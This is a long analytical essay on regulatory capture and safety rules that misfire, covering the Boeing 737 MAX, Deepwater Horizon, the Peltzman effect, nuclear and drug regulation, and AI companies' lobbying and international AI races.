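The remedy also depends on how bad the capture is. Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $60 million. If industry influence reduces the benefit by $25 million, the rule still has a net benefit of $15 million a year, so abolishing it would make the public worse off. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If influence reduced the benefit by $50 million, the rule would cost $10 million a year more than it saved. They call this strong capture and think it is rare. Even then, the answer may be a new agency with better rules, especially if the industry's aim was to have no effective rules.

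### The Boeing 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the two crashes partly to "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee's Republican members called it "partisan". But the report drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, far more evidence than most claims of capture have.

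A House committee found that competition from the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). For the 737 MAX, Boeing put larger engines on an old design, which made the plane less stable in some situations, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep the plane level. MCAS caused the second crash, in Ethiopia, in much the same way.

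Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training proved necessary.

Boeing paid the employees who did certification work for the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes this practice as nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

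Whether this was capture depends on the decision. The evidence is clearest where FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, because the industry acted deliberately and the agency changed its position. But those disputes concerned the MAX's rudder cables and another model's lightning protection, which did not cause the crashes. With MCAS, the main problem seems to have been that the FAA did not know how dangerous the system was. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency, which it would have had less need to do if it had already controlled the agency.

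The FAA also delegated certification work in large part because it lacked resources. In 2019 its acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The evidence supports a charge of partial capture, but the crashes resulted mostly from concealment, which delegation made easier. It was also weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because flying had become very safe under the same agency.

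### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while finishing a well for BP. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. It was responsible for safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue.

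The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that MMS had tried under several administrations to require companies to have a documented plan for managing the risks of all their operations, including their contractors' work. The industry opposed the rule, and MMS adopted it only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the delay at nearly 20 years. It adds that the agency halved the required frequency of tests on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

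MMS had also proposed that companies report more data on accidents, partly so it could identify trends before a disaster. The industry complained about the cost, the White House budget office agreed, and MMS dropped the idea. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas, which might have warned the agency that a serious accident was becoming more likely.

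Some of the gaps in the rules were directly related to the explosion. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon misread the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether the cement is holding back the oil and gas. MMS did not require this test or set out how to do it, according to the passage reproduced in Landowner Law's *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

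The delayed safety rule comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The agency had decided what the public interest required, the industry openly opposed it, and the agency gave way. It is less certain that the rule would have prevented the explosion, because a company with a good written plan can still misread a test.

Other failures at MMS seem to have come more from a lack of resources than from capture. The number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, but the agency had only about 60 inspectors for the whole Gulf. One speaker at a U.S. House hearing said that MMS had struggled to recruit qualified engineers and inspectors. After the disaster, the Interior Department split up the agency, which ended the most obvious conflict of interest. But GAO later found that the department still had trouble hiring staff and assessing risks,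 which suggests that capture was not the only problem.

The political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that much of the pressure on MMS to favour drilling came from voters and elected politicians, who wanted oil and revenue and gave the agency conflicting aims. If he is right, the agency was partly doing what the public wanted. But the commission also describes how the industry successfully sought help from Congress to speed up permits and weaken safety rules. Companies that can influence a regulator's budget and legal duties may not need to influence the regulator directly, so a lack of resources can result from capture.

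### AI companies and their regulators

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, is an early account of regulatory capture in AI, based on interviews with 17 policy experts. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals over others. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Because these counts reflect experts' fears, they don't establish that companies had changed any policy.

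Since then the industry has spent openly on elections. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

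This spending is good evidence of intent, but the companies want different things. In Stigler's theory an industry wins partly because its opponents are disorganised, and that advantage shrinks when rich companies are on both sides. It may not shrink much if one side has five times as much money.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and organisations that evaluated models would need no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise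 enough" and would change. The draft shows what a company asked for, which researchers usually cannot see, but it does not yet show a shift in policy because Congress has not passed it.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that on 1 August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, and that it previewed the framework to selected technology companies without publishing it. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from those meetings. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking for the framework's release. Some secrecy may be justified if the document describes how to test for dangerous abilities. But companies that have read it can prepare for a review, while their competitors have to guess what it requires. Outsiders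 also cannot check whether the selected companies influenced the text.

### Shutting out rivals or escaping a race

A leading AI company that asks for regulation may want to burden its competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, are eroding their commercial lead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer another explanation, that the company may want to escape a race it cannot safely leave on its own.

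We can't tell which motive a company has just from the fact that it would profit from a rule. In the earlier two-firm example, a rule that made both firms careful would raise each firm's expected payoff from 20 to 47 without excluding anyone. But the two readings lead to different predictions about other things.

| Evidence | Shutting out rivals | Escaping a race |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the company prefers | Licences and paperwork with high fixed costs | Limits on the speed or risk of the most advanced work |
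| Treatment of small, low-risk developers | Opposes exemptions | Accepts exemptions |
| Private lobbying | Softens the duties that would bind the company itself | Matches its public statements |
| Change in market position | Support fades if the rule starts to favour rivals | Support continues whether the company leads or trails |

The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei's proposal for a compulsory waiting period would slow Anthropic's own research, which fits an attempt to slow a race better than an attempt to exclude competitors. The leaked bill fits neither very well, because unlicensed evaluators and a high bar for blocking models would do little to achieve either aim. The bill looks more like an attempt to replace stricter rules with lighter ones, which would be corrosive capture, or a compromise designed to win votes in Congress. Earlier drafts of the bill and records of Anthropic's meetings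 with legislators would help distinguish these explanations.

A company can have both motives, and a selfish motive does not make a rule bad. Some steamboat owners supported licences for engineers partly to improve their own position, and the licences were still a good idea. Legislators should probably focus less on why a company supports a bill than on whether the bill reduces the danger and whether a version that is cheaper to comply with would exclude fewer competitors.

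### Safeguards

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. This lets consumer groups, journalists and rival companies follow the process and leaves a record that courts can examine. Companies can still afford to write more and better comments than anyone else, but Susan Webb Yackee's study of the Department of Transportation suggests that comments from state and local officials can provide a counterweight. The White House framework had no such process, so publishing it would be an easy first improvement.

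Secure funding helps a regulator hire people who can judge a company's claims. The money can come from the industry if the law fixes the amount and companies cannot choose another regulator. American nuclear operators pay most of the NRC's budget through fees on those terms, whereas the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had to compete for fees. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, warns against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote innovation or growth. It finds that this can compromise safety without much public benefit, which is consistent with what happened at MMS.

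Outside experts reduce a regulator's dependence on what companies tell it. Kwak recommends academic advisory boards, and officials whose job is to argue against the agency's prevailing view. But many AI researchers need money, computing power or access to models from the companies they would have to assess, so a regulator would need to pay for some independent research.

Simple rules leave less room for quiet concessions, because an outsider can see whether a company has followed them. A requirement to test a blowout preventer every week is much easier to check than a requirement to manage risk well. But simple rules miss unusual dangers and go out of date. The commission therefore recommended adding a "safety case", as used in the North Sea, where each operator must show how it will control the risks of its particular operation. A safety case can cover hazards that no general rule anticipated,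 but it requires a regulator skilled enough to find the flaws in a company's argument. An understaffed agency would do better with a few simple rules that it can enforce.

Several overseers are harder to influence than one, because a company has to persuade all of them. Courts can strike down a poorly reasoned decision, and a separate body can investigate accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. But an extra overseer may give companies another place to lobby, as the budget office did when it helped stop the reporting rule for offshore drilling. Dividing responsibility can also leave each agency with too few experts. Having several overseers works best when each has authority over every company, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one, as some American banks could before the 2008 financial crisis.

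## Rules that misfire

A rule can do harm even when nobody has captured the regulator and every company obeys. It misfires if it raises total risk or destroys more benefit than it saves, and it backfires if the regulated product itself becomes less safe. The clearest demonstration of backfiring is a theoretical result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which proves that a minimum standard can lower the safety of a product that two companies develop one after the other.

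### A weak floor under a shared product

Many AI products pass through two companies, one that makes a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. A simplified version of the proof ignores the product's performance and considers only its safety. The maker adds some safety first, and the adapter then adds more. The two companies equally split the revenue, which equals the product's total safety, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

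Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because the cost of adding more would exceed its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is 0.5, and each company gains 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Suppose the law forbids the adapter to sell a product with total safety below 0.45, slightly less than the market already provides. The maker then adds no safety, which saves it 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.025 in revenue, because the adapter has to make up most of the missing safety. The adapter still earns a little, so it complies rather than abandoning the product, but it has no reason to go above 0.45.

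| Rule | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Total safety | Maker gains | Adapter gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Final product must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Final product must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Maker must add 0.3; final product must reach 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Without the rule, the maker could not profit from this. If the maker added nothing, the adapter would still add only 0.25, and the maker's gain would fall to 0.125. The floor guarantees that somebody else will do the work. Benjamin Laufer, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, compares the floor to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

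In this example, any safety floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the adapter reduces safety. A floor of 0.6 raises safety, but the maker then leaves the adapter with no profit. If the law instead requires 0.3 of the maker and 0.6 of the final product, safety rises and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. The law serves as a commitment device for both companies, which could not have reached this result by a simple promise because the adapter moves last. Once the maker had added 0.3, the adapter could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.3 and earn 0.2125 instead of 0.21.

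In the model, whenever the two companies share revenue and their costs rise with the square of what they add, some weak floor on the adapter lowers safety. A floor at or above the unregulated level never does. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. Backfiring still occurs in every such game where each company would invest in both without regulation. It can occur when both companies face floors, if the adapter's is too weak, but not when only the maker faces one. Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue split does not prevent it.

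The proof shows that a harmful floor exists, but not how often legislators would choose one or how much damage it would do. It covers one maker and one adapter, with no competitors. A maker that stopped investing in safety might lose customers to a rival, which would make backfiring less likely. On the other hand, the proof assumes that the adapter can always replace the safety work the maker leaves out. A real adapter may be unable to find or repair a flaw buried in the underlying model, and the product could then be worse than the proof predicts.

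For a rule to backfire, customers must also be willing to pay for safety. Otherwise neither company would provide any without a rule, and a minimum standard could not make things worse. The result therefore applies more to an unreliable medical assistant than to a risk that falls mostly on outsiders, such as a model helping someone plan a pandemic. But companies already spend something on the second kind of risk, to protect their reputations or keep their staff, so a very weak rule might still reduce that spending.

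### Drivers who feel protected

Users of a product can also respond to a safety rule by taking more risks. The best-known example is the American car standards of the 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they required seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers who expect to survive a crash will drive less carefully. He found that the rules made crashes less deadly for people in cars, but that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose enough to leave total deaths unchanged.

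If Peltzman had been right about how much safety equipment encourages riskier driving, car safety standards would only have moved deaths from drivers to people outside the car. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect or none. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the benefits of the equipment far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of riskier driving. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* reports that Peltzman accepted some criticisms of how he had used the data.

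Seat belt laws provide better evidence, because American states passed them at different times and researchers can compare states with and without them. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. Their main estimates show no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, though a few alternative estimates do show a rise, including some that give more weight to populous states. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, also found no significant support for Peltzman's theory, although belts saved fewer lives than the government's estimates implied.

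The strongest modern evidence for Peltzman's view concerns airbags and antilock brakes. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, several hundred of whom switched to cars with this equipment. Careful drivers were more likely to buy it, which can make it look more effective than it is. After allowing for this, the study found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had used the extra protection to travel faster. But it did not measure drivers' speed, and its original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to rule out a useful reduction in injuries.

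Riskier driving would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of seat belts to drivers. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* reports a government estimate that lap-and-shoulder belts reduce a driver's risk of death by 42% in frontal crashes between vehicles. Belted drivers would need to have about 72% more of these crashes to be no safer than before. Kahane calculates that belts and other vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. That figure probably somewhat overstates what the rules achieved, because it includes some equipment that no law required and does not deduct deaths from riskier driving.

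Risk compensation seems more likely when people notice the protection and have something to gain by taking more risk. Partial automation in cars meets both conditions. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study in which drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while Volvo's system was helping them drive. Some did so while obeying the system's requirement to touch the wheel every few seconds. The requirement clearly failed to keep them attentive, though more distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes.

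Companies in a race have much more to gain from speed than a driver on the way to work. In Gan's model of three AI labs, compulsory safety spending made research less dangerous, so the labs sped up their research and lost part of the safety benefit. This is Peltzman's mechanism, and it is a reason to combine a minimum safety standard with some limit on speed.

### Nuclear power and the fuel burned instead

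A rule that makes one product safer but more expensive may push people towards a more dangerous substitute. Critics of nuclear regulation think this happened in the United States, where reactors became so expensive that utilities burned coal and gas instead.

For a 2016 paper in Energy Policy, Jessica Lovering and two colleagues collected the construction costs of nuclear reactors, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. Reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun about five years later cost $1,800 to $2,500. Reactors still under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident eventually cost between $1,800 and $11,000.

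In his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, on top of inflation. Some rules changed during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work while interest accumulated on their loans. In 2020, a team led by Philip Eash-Gates at MIT attributed less of the cost increase to regulation. They found that over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from factors such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, and that the cost of the concrete and steel containment building rose only partly because of safety rules. The two accounts overlap, since a plant whose design must change during construction also needs more engineers and supervisors.

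Other causes had nothing to do with safety. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973 and interest rates rose, and utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Lovering and her colleagues found that costs fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly under fairly stable rules. So a strict but stable rule may cost much less than one that keeps changing.

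The harm from burning fossil fuels instead is easier to estimate. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that accidents and air pollution in Europe kill about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant with average European pollution replaced it, about 200 more people would die each year, or 8,000 over 40 years. For comparison, a group of United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Some other estimates are several times higher because they include small doses to people across Europe.

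Germany provides more direct evidence that closing reactors causes deaths. After the Fukushima disaster, the government decided to close all the country's reactors, and coal replaced much of their output. Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Because Germany banned nuclear power, this estimate does not show how many reactors stricter safety rules prevented in the United States.

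The number of deaths that American nuclear regulation caused by raising costs is very uncertain. It depends on how many more reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules, whether those reactors would have replaced coal or gas, and how many accidents the rules prevented. Another serious accident might have closed the whole industry, as the operators feared after Three Mile Island.

Utilities switched to coal partly because the law let them release its pollution cheaply. One alternative to weaker nuclear rules was a corrective tax on every power source, equal to its expected harm. This would have made coal less attractive without lowering nuclear safety. The mistake was arguably to regulate nuclear power much more strictly than coal, its main substitute.

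### Drugs delayed and drugs kept off the market

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around 1960. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug, judging the evidence of its safety inadequate. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that dealt mainly with whether drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended a system in which a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within a fixed period.

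By Peltzman's count in a 1973 paper, the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the paper, he argued that the harm from delaying good drugs exceeded the benefit of keeping bad ones off the market by orders of magnitude. A dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone with a headache, but the law applied much the same standard to both.

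Part of the fall would have happened anyway. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and two colleagues found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had not passed such a strict law. The American law probably made a real difference, but a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 exaggerates it.

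Counting new drugs also treats keeping a useless drug off the market as a loss. After 1962 the FDA had to review whether the drugs it had approved since 1938, on evidence of safety alone, were effective. It eventually found that about 1,050 of the roughly 3,400 products in the review were not. People who took them wasted money and may have gone without a treatment that worked.

Drug regulators also have a personal reason to be slow. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to face its victims in a congressional hearing. If the official delays a good drug, the people who die are hard to identify, and their families may never know that the drug could have helped. AIDS changed this in the 1980s, because patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and organised protests. By the end of the decade the FDA was letting some of them have drugs that had passed only the first of the usual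 three phases of human trials.

Congress later reduced the delay for other patients without abandoning the 1962 standard. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from dangerous drugs at 56,000 years at most, even if the faster reviews were to blame for every drug approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons. If these figures are roughly right, much of the harm from delay came from a shortage of staff, which is easier to fix than a badly designed law.

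The case for quick approval is strongest when the people who bear a product's risks also benefit from it and a regulator can withdraw it if it proves harmful, as with most medicines. These conditions don't hold for a technology that could cause an irreversible disaster for people who never agreed to use it, although delaying its benefits would still lead to deaths.

### Rules that outlive or reverse their purpose

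Parliament wrote Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 for heavy steam engines, but the law later covered light cars too. Some of its requirements were doubtful from the start. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* quotes a debate in which one member, Acton Ayrton, objected that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones and said he almost believed ten miles an hour would be better in London than the proposed two. Members also disagreed about whether the person carrying the flag should walk at least 60 yards ahead, at most 60, or some other distance.

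Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for strict limits on self-propelled vehicles, and a rule that protects an established industry tends to keep its defenders after it becomes less necessary for safety. When Parliament revised the 1865 law in 1878, it stopped requiring the person walking ahead of the vehicle to carry a flag and let them walk closer, but it kept the speed limits. In 1896 it raised the national limit to 14 miles an hour. The fears of 1865 were reasonable for the engines of the time, so the law's worst mistake was probably to define the vehicles by the absence of a horse rather than by their weight or ability to stop.

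The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, has sometimes worked against its own purpose. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or permit them. If the effects may be significant, the agency must publish a full impact statement. Opponents can sue if they think the statement left something out, so agencies protect themselves by writing more. The White House office that oversees the process found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average and typically ran to several hundred pages.

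The law also applies to projects that would help the environment. New York's plan to reduce traffic and pollution by charging drivers who enter the busiest part of Manhattan needed a federal review that exceeded 4,000 pages with its appendices. The state approved the charge in 2019 and drivers began paying it in January 2025, though politics caused part of the delay, including a pause by the governor. In the forests of the American West, controlled burning can prevent much larger wildfires. The Property and Environment Research Center, a group that favours market solutions, found in 2022 that burns needing a full statement began an average of 7.2 years after the review started, and a forest can burn down while it waits.

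Defenders of the law point out that fewer than 1% of federal decisions need a full statement. John Ruple and two colleagues studied about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and attributed many delays to understaffing, turnover and slow answers from applicants. Reviews have also led agencies to improve or drop bad projects, a benefit that figures on delay don't measure. In 2023 Congress kept the requirement but set a two-year deadline for most full statements, along with page limits. A deadline will help only if agencies have enough staff to meet it, as the FDA did once companies paid for more reviewers.

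Both laws made it easy to object to something new, and neither made anyone responsible for measuring the harm caused by delay. An American impact statement has to discuss what happens if the project does not go ahead, but no official has to justify the years spent writing it.

### Spotting a misfire in advance

Regulators sometimes recognize before adopting a safety rule that it could do more harm than good. American airlines let children under two travel on a parent's lap, and safety investigators have long wanted the Federal Aviation Administration to require a separate seat with a restraint. In a 2003 paper, Thomas Newman and two colleagues estimated that this would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in plane crashes. But families would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead. If more than 5% to 10% of them did, the extra road deaths would exceed the lives saved in the air.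 The agency decided in 2005 not to require the seats, though it still advises parents to use them.

That calculation needed only the benefit of the rule, the number of people who would switch and the danger of what they would switch to. A similar calculation for nuclear power would have compared the risks of a reactor with those of coal. Since the early 1980s a White House office has reviewed the expected costs and benefits of major American regulations, which gives agencies a reason to make such comparisons before a rule takes effect. But the estimates are only as reliable as the data, and nobody has accident rates for a technology that is just coming into use.

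Regulators can check whether a safety standard is likely to backfire without using accident rates. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a minimum safety standard for the adapter lowers safety only if it is below the level the companies would reach without it. A regulator can therefore measure current practice before setting the standard, and should be suspicious of one that every company already meets. Fast Company Middle East suggests also asking how the companies that a proposal does not target will respond. Regulators could require those companies to report their safety spending or test results, so that a cut is visible before an accident.

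Regulators can also introduce a rule in some places or for some products first, and count harm to everyone, including people who never use the product. American states adopted seat belt laws at different times, and police recorded deaths outside cars as well as inside them, so researchers could test Peltzman's claim about pedestrians by checking whether belts put them in more danger. A staged introduction is less useful against a rare catastrophe, because a few years without one would be almost no evidence that the rule worked. For those risks, regulators have to watch how companies respond to the rule, such as whether they work faster or leave more of the testing to others.

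## When governments compete as well

Restraining a race between companies requires a rule that binds all of them, but a national government can bind only the companies within its reach. Governments also compete with each other for military power and industry. Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that this competition makes governments poor guardians against the dangers of AI, even if companies are poor guardians too.

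### Tabarrok's argument and the replies to it

Politicians answer to people who live in their country and vote in the next election. Most victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born, so Tabarrok expects governments to neglect the risk, much as they neglect climate change and leave debts to their successors. Governments also have strong reasons to want AI for weapons, policing and propaganda. His main precedent is nuclear technology, where governments heavily restricted civilian reactors while racing each other to build bombs. AI laws could similarly hold back the useful civilian applications and leave the most dangerous military ones alone.

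Tabarrok expects well-organised groups to shape the civilian rules. At a Senate hearing in 2023, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. A third quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Even a successful campaign can produce the wrong law; for example, environmental reviews can delay clean energy. Tabarrok concludes that finding fault with companies does not justify regulation without a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve companies' incentives.

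In the comments on the post, cousin_it applied the same test to companies, asking why anyone should entrust human survival to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that asset prices make owners look further ahead, though this works only for losses that the owners would bear. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know it often fails but expect a world without it to be worse. He favors only some kinds of new regulation. His minimal proposal is that companies publicly report what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can build AGI in secret, and publish their reasons for believing that the systems have the intended goals.

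Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried that regulation strong enough to satisfy people who consider catastrophe very likely could itself cause one, either through totalitarian control or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Another commenter, Rudi C, called human extinction preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, replied that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause partly to prepare for that. Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal, a single United Nations project in which many countries vote on each major training run, would divide control among governments but put all the technology in one place. Ngo's worry is a good reason not to give one state exclusive control of advanced AI, but a much weaker argument against a duty to publish test results.

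Tabarrok's argument depends on two premises, and the first is that governments have no better reason than companies to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's people, including 34 million Americans. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a law that cut the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $340 billion to Americans alone. Shareholders in a $1 trillion company could lose at most $1 trillion, so the same law would protect only $1 billion of their investment. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore have far more reason to act. Elections are a bigger problem than national self-interest, because voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster.

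The objection that regulating companies would leave the military AI race untouched has some force. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. But leaving companies unregulated would not stop governments from building dangerous AI either. Limiting what governments build would take more law, including agreements between states.

### Companies that can leave

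Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. Steamboat captains did this in the 1840s by looking for lenient inspectors in other ports. Shipowners still do it by registering their ships in countries with light rules. In 1982, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships that entered their ports and to detain unsafe ones. Shipowners can change a ship's flag more easily than they can stop using ports such as Rotterdam and Hamburg.

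An AI law that applies wherever a company sells its product is harder to escape than one that applies only where the company trains its models. Such a law is also harder to escape in a large market than in a small one. Companies' threats to leave deserve some scepticism. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the evidence submitted with it also blamed shortages of talent and investment. The law professor Anu Bradford attributes Europe's technology gap mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

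But a rule about sales does little when the danger comes from abroad. A government that keeps an unsafe medical chatbot out of its hospitals can still face a pandemic started with the help of a model trained elsewhere. It also cannot use access to its market to influence a foreign company that keeps its most powerful model for internal use.

### The case for deregulating to win

Fear of a foreign rival can stop a government from adopting a rule before any company moves. An American legislator who believes China will build powerful AI anyway may conclude that a safety law would only affect who builds it first. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting policy of deregulating now to win the race and dealing with safety afterwards. The policy makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

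- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly close.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri thinks all three are false. He disputes that a lead would last, citing a popular chatbot ranking. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and far more private investment. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods or lose them to hackers, and the same work becomes cheaper for followers.

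In a race, the number of months a rival needs to catch up matters more than the gap in ratings, which does not measure it. In late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones. Such a lead may become more valuable. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 4.3 months, the models of a developer six months ahead can handle tasks 2.6 times as long as its rival's can. If AI-assisted research halved the doubling time, the same lead would mean tasks seven times as long. Followers have so far been able to close such a lead, but it might then become decisive.

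Abiri points out that China regulates too. Its security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months in 2023, though later models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. American companies are therefore not competing with an unregulated rival, but the early delay was about as long as the lead in question. Abiri also cites a British scheme that let financial start-ups test products under supervision and cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with. Another study estimated the gain in funding at about 15%.

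Good procedures can save time, but some rules, such as compulsory waiting periods, are meant to slow development. In Gan's model of three AI labs, a shared limit on speed reduced the danger more than a minimum level of safety spending did.

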